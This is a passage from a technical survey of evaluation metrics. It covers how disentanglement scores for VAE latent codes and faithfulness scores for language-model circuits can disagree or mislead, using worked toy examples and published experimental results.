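The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores measure how the code varies when one factor is fixed. The BetaVAE score uses pairs of pictures that share one randomly chosen factor, such as scale, and differ freely in everything else. The dimension that encodes scale should barely differ within a pair. A linear classifier predicts which factor was fixed from the absolute differences between the paired codes, averaged over a batch, and its accuracy is the score. The FactorVAE score uses a batch of pictures with one factor fixed and finds the dimension that varies least, relative to its usual variation. A majority vote then assigns each dimension to a factor, and the score is how often this assignment gives the correct factor.

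The other four metrics start from a table of how strongly each dimension relates to each factor, and they differ in how they fill in the table and how they boil it down to one number. The mutual information gap (MIG) fills it with the mutual information, in bits, between dimension and factor. For each factor it takes the most informative dimension and subtracts the runner-up:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

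Here $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the factors, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two dimensions that contain the most information about $v_k$, and $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy, its total information in bits. SAP (separated attribute predictability) instead measures the gap between how well the best and second-best single dimensions predict the factor.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. One trains a model, such as a random forest, to predict each factor from the whole code, and reads off the importance $R_{ij}$ of dimension $j$ for predicting factor $i$. The disentanglement score looks at one dimension at a time and asks how concentrated its importance is:

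$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{kj}}.$$

A dimension's score $D_j$ is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of the $D_j$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so a dimension that predicts nothing has little effect. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor across the dimensions, and informativeness measures how well the dimensions predict the factors.

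The sixth metric, by Ridgeway and Mozer, is called Modularity after the property it targets. For each dimension it finds the factor with the most mutual information and compares the rest with it:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i\neq\star} I(v_i;z_j)^2}{(K-1)\,I(v_\star;z_j)^2},$$

where $v_\star$ is that best factor. The score is the average over dimensions.

### Two codes in opposite orders

Suppose the data have only two factors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each an independent fair coin flip and therefore worth one bit.

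Code A has three dimensions. The first two are both copies of $v_1$, and the third is a copy of $v_2$.

Code B has two. The first shows $v_1$ on a random 80% of inputs and $v_2$ on the other 20%, together with a flag that tells which of the two it is showing. The second does the same with the factors exchanged. (A single number can hold the value and the flag, for example ±2 for the dimension's own factor and ±1 for the other.)

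The first dimension of code B gives away $v_1$ completely 80% of the time and reveals nothing about it otherwise, so it has 0.8 bits of mutual information with $v_1$ and, by the same reasoning, 0.2 bits with $v_2$. This gives

$$\text{MIG}_A = \tfrac12\big[(1-1)+(1-0)\big] = 0.5, \qquad \text{MIG}_B = \tfrac12\big[(0.8-0.2)+(0.8-0.2)\big] = 0.6.$$

If the importances in DCI are set equal to the mutual informations, every dimension of code A has all its importance on one factor, so code A scores 1. Each dimension of code B scores $1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28$. DCI disentanglement therefore ranks code A above code B, the reverse of MIG's ranking.

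The remaining metrics are easy to work out for the same codes. SAP here uses classification accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.

| Metric | What it rewards | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | A recognisable trace of the fixed factor | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| MIG | One dimension per factor | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| SAP | One dimension per factor | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| DCI completeness | One dimension per factor | 0.68 | 0.28 |
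| DCI disentanglement | One factor per dimension | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Modularity | One factor per dimension | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DCI informativeness (as accuracy) | Predictability | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The rankings reverse partly because the metrics penalise different flaws. MIG penalises code A for wasting a dimension, while DCI disentanglement penalises code B for mixing factors. But even metrics with the same aim can conflict. MIG and DCI completeness both measure how far each factor is confined to one dimension, yet they rank the codes in opposite orders, because MIG subtracts the second-highest mutual information from the highest while completeness uses the whole spread across dimensions. DCI disentanglement and Modularity rank the codes in the same order, but code B scores poorly on the first and almost perfectly on the second. Modularity squares the mutual informations, so a 0.2 next to a 0.8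 hardly affects the score.

MIG's score of 0.5 for code A is also hard to interpret. Code A contains all of $v_1$ twice, but a code that left out $v_1$ and kept only $v_2$ would also score 0.5.

A second copy is a fault for some factors but useful for others. An angle, for instance, jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 when stored as one number, so storing its sine and cosine is often better. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code that stores four angles this way. Its MIG score was 0.0, while its DCI disentanglement score, computed with a random forest, was 1.0. Codes with two or four plain copies of each factor also scored 0.0 on MIG, so MIG does not distinguish a little redundancy from a lot. DCI completeness does, but only with a suitable predictor. With a random forest, it fell from 0.7 for two copies to 0.4 for four. With lasso, a linear regression that drops unneeded inputs, it was 1.0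 for both because lasso kept only one copy.

### Rankings of trained networks

When Chen and colleagues introduced MIG, they trained 200 β-VAEs and ranked them by MIG and by the older BetaVAE score. The two metrics mostly agreed on the best networks, but the network whose two rankings differed most was above 75% of the others on the BetaVAE score and above only 26% on MIG. Chen and colleagues inspected this network's latent code and judged MIG's lower ranking more accurate, because only scale had its own dimension. The two position factors were mixed together, and rotation was encoded in two dimensions that mirrored each other.

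The mixed positions are a real defect, and the BetaVAE score is poorly suited to detecting it. In a later test by Carbonneau and colleagues, the score was perfect for a code in which every dimension was an equal blend of two factors, because the classifier could still identify each factor by which pair of dimensions varied less. The mirrored rotation is a duplicate, as in code A, and counts as an error only if one assumes that each factor should have one dimension. Chen and colleagues do assume this, and they built the assumption into MIG. Their stronger objection to the BetaVAE score was that it depends on the batch size. When they varied the batch size for 20 fixed networks, the networks' ranking changed.

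A year later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) published the largest comparison, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 networks on seven datasets, using six VAE methods, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They scored each network on all six metrics and calculated Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings. Every metric except Modularity correlated with the others, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on the other datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated especially closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

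MIG and DCI are highly correlated in the study, although their scores for codes A and B are far apart. All the networks in the study had ten-dimensional codes, and Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the size of a code links its compactness to its modularity. If a code has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, represents every factor, and uses each dimension for only one factor, then no factor can take up more than one dimension. The high correlation may therefore reflect the codes that VAEs tend to learn more than the metrics themselves.

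The choice of method explained less of the variance in the scores than expected, 37% on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A good run with a poor setting often beat a poor run with a good setting, so a comparison based on a few seeds could easily rank the methods wrongly.

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much the disagreement matters when choosing a setting. They picked the method and penalty strength that scored best on one metric and one dataset, trained a network that way from a new seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen network. On the same metric and dataset, the selected network was at least as good 80.7% of the time. The figure dropped to 62.6% with a different metric, 59.3% with a different dataset, and 54.9% with both different. So even when two metrics' rankings were clearly correlated, choosing a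 setting by one metric helped only modestly in finding a good setting by the other.

Locatello and colleagues proved that researchers cannot, in general, avoid these metrics by choosing a network without using factor labels. For any data that come from independent factors, there is another set of independent factors, each a mixture of all the old ones, that produces exactly the same data. In the simplest case, rotating the axes of two independent normal variables by 45 degrees gives two new independent normal variables, and nothing in the data favours either pair. A method therefore needs built-in assumptions to select one set of factors. Scoring the result with a metric also requires someone to declare which factors are the true ones, and that choice is partly a convention.

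Carbonneau and colleagues repeated the setting-selection exercise with 36 β-VAEs on two of the harder datasets, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographed toys). They ranked the networks by each metric and computed Kendall correlations between the rankings. Many were weak and some were negative, even between metrics meant to measure the same property. Code size is a likelier cause of this disagreement than the use of Kendall rather than Spearman correlations. The networks' codes ranged from 2 to 64 dimensions, while those of Locatello and colleagues all had ten. Kendall values are usually closer to zero than Spearman values, but that cannot explain the negative correlations.

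### When codes differ in size

Results from contrastive learning support this explanation. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, and it usually needs codes of about 1,000 dimensions. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) compared one such network, BYOL, with ten-dimensional VAEs on SmallNORB. The VAEs' results were reasonably consistent across metrics, but BYOL did well on the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement and poorly on MIG and SAP.

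Each group of metrics has a bias that grows with the size of the code. Classifier-based metrics can score large codes too high, because a classifier with 1,000 inputs is likely to find some that are useful by chance. On dSprites, an untrained 1,000-dimensional network with random weights had a FactorVAE score of 61.4 out of 100, close to that of many trained VAEs. MIG and SAP can score large codes too low, because the second most informative of 1,000 dimensions is nearly always almost as informative as the first.

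In response, the study proposes its own metric, MED, which replaces the trained predictor's importances in the DCI formula with mutual information. Codes A and B above were scored this way, so their MED scores are also 1 and 0.28. MED took under 20 seconds on a network for which DCI with boosted trees took more than 14 hours. BYOL's MED score was close to those of the VAEs on dSprites (31.3 against 32.6 for β-VAE) but far below them on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes (6.0 against 52.5).

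A variant called top-k MED scores only the best few dimensions for each factor, and BYOL ranked first on dSprites under it with 53.7. Choosing those dimensions requires the factor labels, though, and the best two of 1,000 candidates will look good partly by chance. The study gave every method 1,000 dimensions for this comparison, so the ranking is fairer than the absolute scores.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the number of dimensions by constructing representations by hand instead of training them. They mixed five independent factors linearly, so that every dimension contained some of each, and varied only the number of dimensions. DCI disentanglement should have stayed low, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. With more mixtures available, a predictor can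 presumably find a few that happen to weight a given factor heavily and rely mostly on those. DCI, MIG and every other metric they rated failed their test of stability under extra dimensions.

### What newer work has repaired

Practice has improved in that papers now often report several metrics and say which property each is meant to measure. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) uses DCI for modularity, MIG for compactness and a newer score, OMES, for both together. *L-VAE* (2025) uses six metrics from Carbonneau and colleagues' software, chosen to cover all three properties. However, it counts the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores as measures of modularity, and neither measured modularity properly in Carbonneau and colleagues' tests.

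Implementations of the same metric also differ. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) evaluates VAEs with five metrics, which gave conflicting results. BetaVAE scores barely differed between architectures, ranging from 0.225 to 0.238 on Shapes3D. The paper describes the BetaVAE score as a test of how well factor values can be predicted from the code, but in the original definition a classifier has to identify which factor stayed fixed. The paper's scores may therefore not be comparable with BetaVAE scores elsewhere.

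MIG-sup, which predates the 2022 review, is a fairly simple remedy for MIG's failure to detect dimensions that mix factors. It computes the gap for each dimension instead of each factor, subtracting the dimension's mutual information with the second-best factor from that with the best. Code A then scores 1 and code B scores 0.6, the same order as under DCI. But MIG-sup requires deciding which dimensions to include. It cannot distinguish a dimension that encodes an unmeasured factor from an empty one, and such a dimension lowers the average unless a threshold excludes it. Carbonneau and colleagues found that MIG-sup and Modularity both fail in this way when the labels cover only some of the factors, as is normal outside synthetic data.

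*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that, in a simplified linear model, MIG goes to zero as the link between code and factors weakens, which is what a very strong penalty causes. The paper calls this a degeneracy and replaces MIG with $I_m$, a metric that rewards dimensions that line up with a factor and penalises redundant ones. A score of zero seems right for an empty code, but MIG also gives zero to a code that stores every factor perfectly in duplicate, so the score alone cannot distinguish a collapsed code from a redundant one.

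Nobody knows the complete set of true factors for photographs, so *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) counts how many of a method's features reappear when it is retrained from a different seed. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the paper's own method, entropy-ordered flows, reproduced up to 150 features, while tuned variants of β-VAE reproduced at most 16. This test measures reliability without requiring the true factors, so a method that mixed the same factors in the same way every time would also pass.

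Correlated factors remain a problem. Nearly all the standard datasets draw their factors independently, but factors in real data are correlated, as a fruit's colour is with its type. Suppose the two coin flips from the earlier example agree 90% of the time, and a code copies each into its own dimension. The code is disentangled, but the dimension for $v_2$ now carries 0.53 bits of information about $v_1$ because the flips are correlated. MIG falls from 1 to 0.47 and MED from 1 to 0.07. DCI with a decision tree stays at 1, because the tree predicts each factor perfectly from the correct dimension and does not use the other. MED saves a lot of time on large codes by using mutual information instead of a trained predictor, but here that lowers its score even though the code is disentangled.

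Joshi and colleagues found DCI more robust to correlation than MIG, though not immune. Its score for a perfect code dipped when one factor was an exact function of another, as the resistance of a wire is a function of its temperature. The predictor then has two dimensions to choose from and divides the importance between them. A harder case arises when a factor depends on two others jointly, as voltage is current times resistance. A code that omits the voltage has lost nothing, since one can calculate it, but none of the metrics they examined recognises this. They checked six metrics, MIG and DCI disentanglement among them, against four requirements:

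- the score should not change because the factors are correlated
- it should drop when the code loses an independent factor, and only then
- extra dimensions should not affect it
- a random code should score about zero

No metric met all four criteria. DCI disentanglement partly met three and failed the one on extra dimensions, while MIG partly met the last and failed the others. The study leaves out factors with discrete values, such as shape, so its results apply most directly to continuous factors, such as position and size.

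These weaknesses matter beyond pictures of shapes because researchers have begun to apply the same metrics to language models. Although disentanglement tests such as RAVEL were made for these models, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses an extended version of DCI to judge how well interpretability methods separate known concepts. Language models have large representations, and labelled examples are often few. Joshi and colleagues describe a model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples. Under such conditions, even random numbers can score well. The mean correlation coefficient, which matches each factor to its most correlated dimension, reached 0.83 on noise with only half as many dimensions as examples. DCI disentanglement was also inflated, but less. Joshi and colleagues advise computing every metric on a random representation of the same size, with the same number of examples,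 and reporting that score next to the real one.

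## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers who look for circuits study language models trained on ordinary text, so they have no list of true factors to check against. They test a circuit much as others test a rationale, by keeping the chosen parts, disabling everything else, and seeing whether the output stays the same. The parts are now internal components rather than words or pixels, but disabling them raises the same problem. A disabled component still has to send some signal to the rest of the network, and the score depends heavily on which signal the researcher picks.

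### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

The most studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like the introduction's example, in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word position to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

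To test the circuit, they ran the model on a sentence and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on similar sentences. They used the average instead of zero because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on a head's typical output. An average removes what varies between sentences, such as which name comes next, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. In the original sentences a name always occurs twice, and averaging over them would have left that clue in the network, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

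The last step is to compare outputs. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Let $\Delta_M$ be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the full model, and $\Delta_C$ the same difference with only the circuit intact. The logit difference recovered is

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_C]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_M]},$$

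where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. The published circuit scored 87%.

The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two outputs over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_w p_M(w)\,\ln\frac{p_M(w)}{p_C(w)}.$$

Here $p_M(w)$ and $p_C(w)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to word $w$. The divergence is 0 when the outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. The two metrics can rank circuits in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. (A difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.)

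| | "Mary" | "John" | All other words | Logit difference recovered | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Circuit X | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.58 |
| Circuit Y | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 82% | 0.02 |

Circuit X gets a perfect score on logit difference because it still makes "Mary" ten times as likely as "John", although it will usually produce neither name. Circuit Y is much closer to the full model overall.

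Many recent papers also subtract a baseline. If $m$ is the chosen output measure and $\varnothing$ stands for the model with everything ablated, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3 in the circuit and 1 with everything ablated. The circuit then recovers 75% of the full model's logit difference (3/4), or 67% if the ablated baseline is subtracted from both values (2/3). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence, so a good value there is near 0 rather than near 1.

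Neither ratio has to stay between 0 and 1. A negative value under the second formula means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that a value above 1 can arise when the parts outside the circuit were, on balance, suppressing the answer. GPT-2 small has heads that suppress the correct name, and a circuit without them could easily score above 100%. A score of 120% is therefore no better than one of 80%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the distance from 1.

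All these formulas test sufficiency. Circuit researchers also test completeness, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. As with words, a circuit can pass the first test and fail the second when the model has substitutes for it. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup name movers, which take over only when the regular name movers are missing. In *Sparse Transformer*, a study of a model trained on simple stories, 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right word at least fivefold in only 11 of the 16. For some prompts, the circuit was enough to reproduce the prediction, but the model could largely make the same prediction without it.

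### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes before calculating any of these scores.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or sparse features |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt |
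| Word positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A node is a component, such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Resampling replaces the ablated value with the value from another prompt. For the IOI task, the other prompt might be the same sentence with three different names.

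The last two choices combine into four tests. In a normal run, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. In a run on a corrupted prompt, inserting the normal signals into the circuit should restore the behaviour, and inserting them everywhere else should not. The tests for preserving and restoring the behaviour both measure how well the circuit matches the full model, but they are not equivalent, because signals inserted into the circuit can also travel through edges outside it, whereas ablating everything else forces the information through the circuit alone.

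Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two matched on all six methodological choices. They then varied the test on the IOI circuit. The original faithfulness score of 87% came from replacing node outputs with averages, taking word positions into account.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
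| Resample instead of averaging | Lower |
| Ignore word positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the other order |
| Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The version with edges and word positions had a median score well above 100%. This version tests Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most directly, because they described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues far less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to a different one.

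The last row of the table involves no change to the network at all. Two invented prompts show the effect.

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average, then divide | 3.25 | 3 | 92% |
| Divide, then average | – | – | 142% |

If the full model's difference on prompt 2 were 0.01 instead of 0.5, that prompt would score 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that very high and very low scores may be cancelling out in the average.

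Wu and colleagues think the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They found that these scores tend to occur where the full model's effect is small, so dividing by it inflates an ordinary error. The invented prompts fit this explanation, since the circuit is off by 1 on the first and by only 0.5 on the second, yet its score on the second looks far worse. But Miller and colleagues reported an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. A few tiny denominators cannot produce that, because the interquartile range excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Some of the variation between prompts therefore probably comes from the circuit itself.

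Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that work this out. Replacing signals with their averages preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The researchers also tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model, averages gave about 33% correct answers, which is chance. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement signals came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pointed to a wrong answer. Even in tiny networks whose program is known, the set of necessary edges depended on the ablation.

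Faithfulness scores still depend on the ablation method in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resampling to identify circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, such circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. One stricter test is causal scrubbing, which swaps in signals from any input that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions much harder to meet than mean ablation, and used mean ablation instead. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of a single number because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

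### Search methods that optimise the score

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Most circuits now come from automatic searches, which use much the same metric that researchers later use to evaluate the results.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts at the model's output and works backwards through the edges. It ablates each edge in turn by resampling and measures how much the output changes, typically by KL divergence. If the output hardly changes, ACDC removes the edge. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit, and by construction removing the others had little effect on the KL divergence.

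Running the model once per edge is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge carries the signal $a_0$ on the corrupted prompt and $a_1$ on the normal one, and $M$ is the output metric, the score is

$$(a_1 - a_0)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two prompts. Suppose $M = a^2$ and the signal goes from 0 to 1. Ablating the edge changes $M$ by 1, but the score is 0 with the gradient from the corrupted prompt and 2 with the gradient from the normal one. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over $K$ evenly spaced inputs $x^k$ between the two prompts:

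$$(a_1 - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}.$$

If the signal in the example rises evenly, four steps give 0.75, and more steps bring the score closer to 1.

Wu and colleagues want edges to score higher when ablating them changes the output more. They consider this especially desirable because unfaithfulness measures how much the output changes when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They prove that EAP-IG can violate this ordering even when the edges' effects are additive, and they propose a variant, CEAP, that satisfies it. When they repeated the search on fresh samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But the two methods had comparable unfaithfulness, so the improvement would not have shown up in the usual metric.

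A search method designed to find faithful circuits can still find ones that score poorly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which kept 5% of the model, 17 of 59 EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data that produced them, and four were at or below zero. One weakness of EAP is that it scores edges one at a time. Ablating a backup head alone changes nothing because the regular name movers still work, so the backup head's edges look unimportant. A high score is therefore some achievement for a search method, but the higher-scoring of two circuits may not be the better one.

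### Worse circuits with better scores

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither could score higher by containing more of the model. They used four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, picking a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and forming acronyms. They also used ten tasks on semi-synthetic models, which are small networks with a known circuit.

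Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Its behavioural score $Q$ was the share of 100 other prompts on which it gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ was the share of valid answers.) They always computed $Q$ by resampling, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt, whatever ablation they used for $F$. If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks the pair when

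$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

In the first experiment, which used no search method, Geng and colleagues took each published or known circuit and replaced between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. When both scores used resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the semi-synthetic ones. With zero ablation, the rate was much higher on some tasks, rising from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than. In the misranked Greater-Than pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

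They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. They ran each method up to 30 times on each task with different random seeds, and compared the distinct circuits that the same method found for the same task. The table shows the share of pairs that were misranked on the pretrained models, and the average loss in $Q$ among those pairs in percentage points.

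| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the metric did not help. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of these pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%. All three metrics gave the worse circuit the better score in 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations, so agreement between them is not a safeguard either. In 144 of those cases, the loss was at least 5 points. Geng and colleagues calculated all three metrics from the same runs of the same ablated networks, so a problem with the replacement signals would affect them all.

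During a faithfulness test, a circuit's components keep computing, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, an average or zero. The circuit may then score well because it copes with these unusual inputs rather than because it matches the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

To test the explanation, they took the misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point and selected 100 whose faithfulness ranking was wrong on both the validation and the test prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and changed nothing else. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. In 60 cases, the smallest of five levels of repair was enough, and it typically involved the connections into just one component.

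### How much the misrankings matter

Since $Q$ always uses resampling, the high rates under mean and zero ablation partly reflect differences between ablation methods. A researcher who regards zero ablation as the right test could equally say that $Q$ is wrong in those pairs. The resampling rates, 13.2% to 24.4%, avoid this problem and are a fairer summary of the failure. Even there, $Q$ measures only answers, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without containing the mechanism the model uses.

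Most of the losses are also small. Among the 959 misranked pairs from the search methods under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs lost 5 points or more. Three of the four pretrained tasks have one answer per prompt, so $Q$ is computed from 300 answers, and a loss of 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap in this experiment, and another 100 test prompts could well reverse the order of two circuits that close together. The edited circuits provide better evidence of serious errors, since 333 of their 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling lost at least 5 points.

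The circuits found for the Docstring task explain the model poorly. The published one gave the intact model's answer on only 34% of test prompts, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit, and the four search methods averaged between 28% and 37%. A misranking on this task therefore means choosing the worse of two poor explanations. The low figure may be partly due to the test, since Miller and colleagues had already found that the published circuit does significantly worse when its edges are resampled than when they are replaced with averages.

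The repair experiment's result of 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence for context distortion than it appears. Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and ran no matched random controls. Putting signals back changes both circuits' scores, and if the scores were close, many arbitrary changes might reverse their order. It would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. But the repairs also worked on new prompts, which rules out simple overfitting to the validation set.

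Misranking was more common on the pretrained models than on the semi-synthetic ones, but much of that gap comes from ties. Pairs with equal $Q$ cannot be misranked but still count in the total, and they make up about 15% of the pretrained pairs and 38% of the semi-synthetic ones. Readers can exclude these ties using the counts that Geng and colleagues published.

| Ablation | Pretrained, all pairs | Pretrained, without ties | Semi-synthetic, all pairs | Semi-synthetic, without ties |
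|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 21% | 8.7% | 14% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 33% | 12.0% | 19% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 49% | 28.9% | 47% |

When ties are excluded, the KL score picks the circuit with the better $Q$ about half the time in both groups under zero ablation. A gap between the groups remains under the other two ablations. Geng and colleagues do not attribute it to the semi-synthetic construction, because the tasks and the available circuits also differ. A small lead in faithfulness is little reason to prefer one circuit over another from the same search, especially under zero ablation.

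### Whether two networks share a circuit

Researchers also compare circuits, for instance to find out whether two models solve a task in the same way. This assumes that each model has only one circuit for the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it circuit non-uniqueness when two different circuits both preserve the behaviour. The circuit found can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them, so averaging over all the templates would combine at least two different circuits.

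Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much a comparison of two networks depends on procedural choices. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, with fixed proof rules and random names. One network was dense, and another had 75% of its weights held at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each network's circuit and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The average was 0.666, about the score of two lists that share eight of their ten heads, so by this measure the networks share most of a circuit.

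However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If all 1,024 heads were tied, both lists would contain the first ten heads and the overlap would be 1. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, and random draws weighted by the groups' scores gave 0.155.

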